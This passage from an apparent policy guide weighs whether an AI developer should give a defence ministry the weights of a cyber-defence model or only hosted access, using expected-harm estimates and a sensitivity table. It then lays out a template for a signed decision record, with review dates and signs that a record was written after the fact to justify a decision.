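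If the ministry had a 1% chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance over three years would be about 3%, and the expected harm would be 30 units. That is more than 20 units, so the developer would refuse to supply the weights and would make the offer.

Each part of it has a precedent. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with OpenAI, which supplies cyber models to the alliance through Daybreak. OpenAI supplies the US military only through the cloud. For the isolated systems, the developer could send cleared engineers to help the ministry use the older model. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a similar programme, which sends engineers to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks.

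To use the hosted part of the offer, the ministry must name its users, keep the defensive work separate from any offensive unit, and let the developer's cleared staff review alerts. The developer will reopen the decision when its tests show that an open-weight model can do what the cyber model does, because a leak would then add little harm.

#### How someone else could decide to supply them

Suppose another person accepts all these estimates but values allied defence twice as highly. The weights would then add 40 units, which is more than the expected harm of 30, and that person would supply them. Whether the two people disagree in practice depends on how well the older model would protect the 50 isolated systems:

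| Protection from the older model, compared with the new one | Extra benefit of the new weights, developer's values | Extra benefit, allied defence valued twice as highly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 25 |

The developer refuses in every row. The other person would supply the weights unless the older model gave more than about 40% of the protection. The older model's performance is therefore the estimate to improve. The developer could run both models on some of the ministry's unclassified systems and compare the serious flaws they find. That would be easier than arguing about how much an ally's defence is worth.

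The leak rate affects the result just as much, but both people use the same rate, so it doesn't explain their disagreement. At 0.5% a year, the expected harm falls to 15 units and both would supply the weights. At 2%, it rises to 59 and neither would. Nobody has measured such rates for well-guarded sites, so the developer should regard its refusal as a close decision.

The ministry also has a good argument that the calculation leaves out. A government order can end hosted access overnight, and Axios reported that the sudden loss of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June stunted the cyber capabilities of allies. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing the hosted service for the whole three years. The older model could take over a fifth of its work, so the expected loss would be a tenth of the remaining 60 units, or 6. Using the developer's own values, that would raise the extra benefit of the weights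 from 20 to 26, still a little short of 30.

Others may object that a company shouldn't make this choice at all. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, who said the company shouldn't alone determine who gets its tools. Baker was arguing for giving vetted US government bodies access, which is easier to reverse than handing over weights. A formal request from the developer's own government to arm this ally would be a good reason to raise the estimate of the benefit, but it wouldn't make a leak from the ministry's site any less likely.

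### The decision record

The developer should write one page for each request before it signs a contract, and attach the tests and calculations.

What to write down:

- The operator, its owners, and the exact model, version, form of supply, users and purpose it asked for.
- The answer to each of the seven questions, with the evidence and its date.
- A low and a high figure for each important estimate, and the figure at which the decision would change.
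- The other forms of supply the developer considered, and why it rejected them.
- The decision and the question that settled it.
- Each condition, with the name of the person who will check it. If nobody can, the record calls it a promise.
- Objections from staff, in their own words.
- The event that would reopen the decision.

Who signs:

- The person who assessed the request.
- A risk or security manager who can refuse it and doesn't report to the sales department.
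- A lawyer, for the question of government permission.
- A senior executive, if weights leave the company or the other signatories disagree.
- An authorised person at the operator, who confirms only the facts about the operator. OpenAI's application form already asks its signatory to do this.

When to review it:

- Thirty days after supply begins, to compare actual use with the declared purpose.
- Every six months for a cyber model and every year for a general one.
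- Before the operator moves to a new model or a higher tier.
- Within three working days of a breach or the event named in the record.

Some records are written to justify a decision already made. A single sign from the list below may have an innocent explanation, such as an emergency. If several appear, someone new should repeat the assessment without being told the first result.

- The record is dated after the contract or the public announcement.
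- It considers only the form of supply that the operator asked for.
- Somebody changed an estimate after seeing the total, without new evidence. In the ministry's case, halving the leak rate would be enough to reverse the refusal.
- The estimate of harm relies on a condition that nobody can check.
- It says a rival's model is just as dangerous, but nobody tested that model.
- It contains no objections, although people raised some in meetings.
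- The reasons differ from those the developer gave the operator or the government.
- No result of any test would have led to a different decision.
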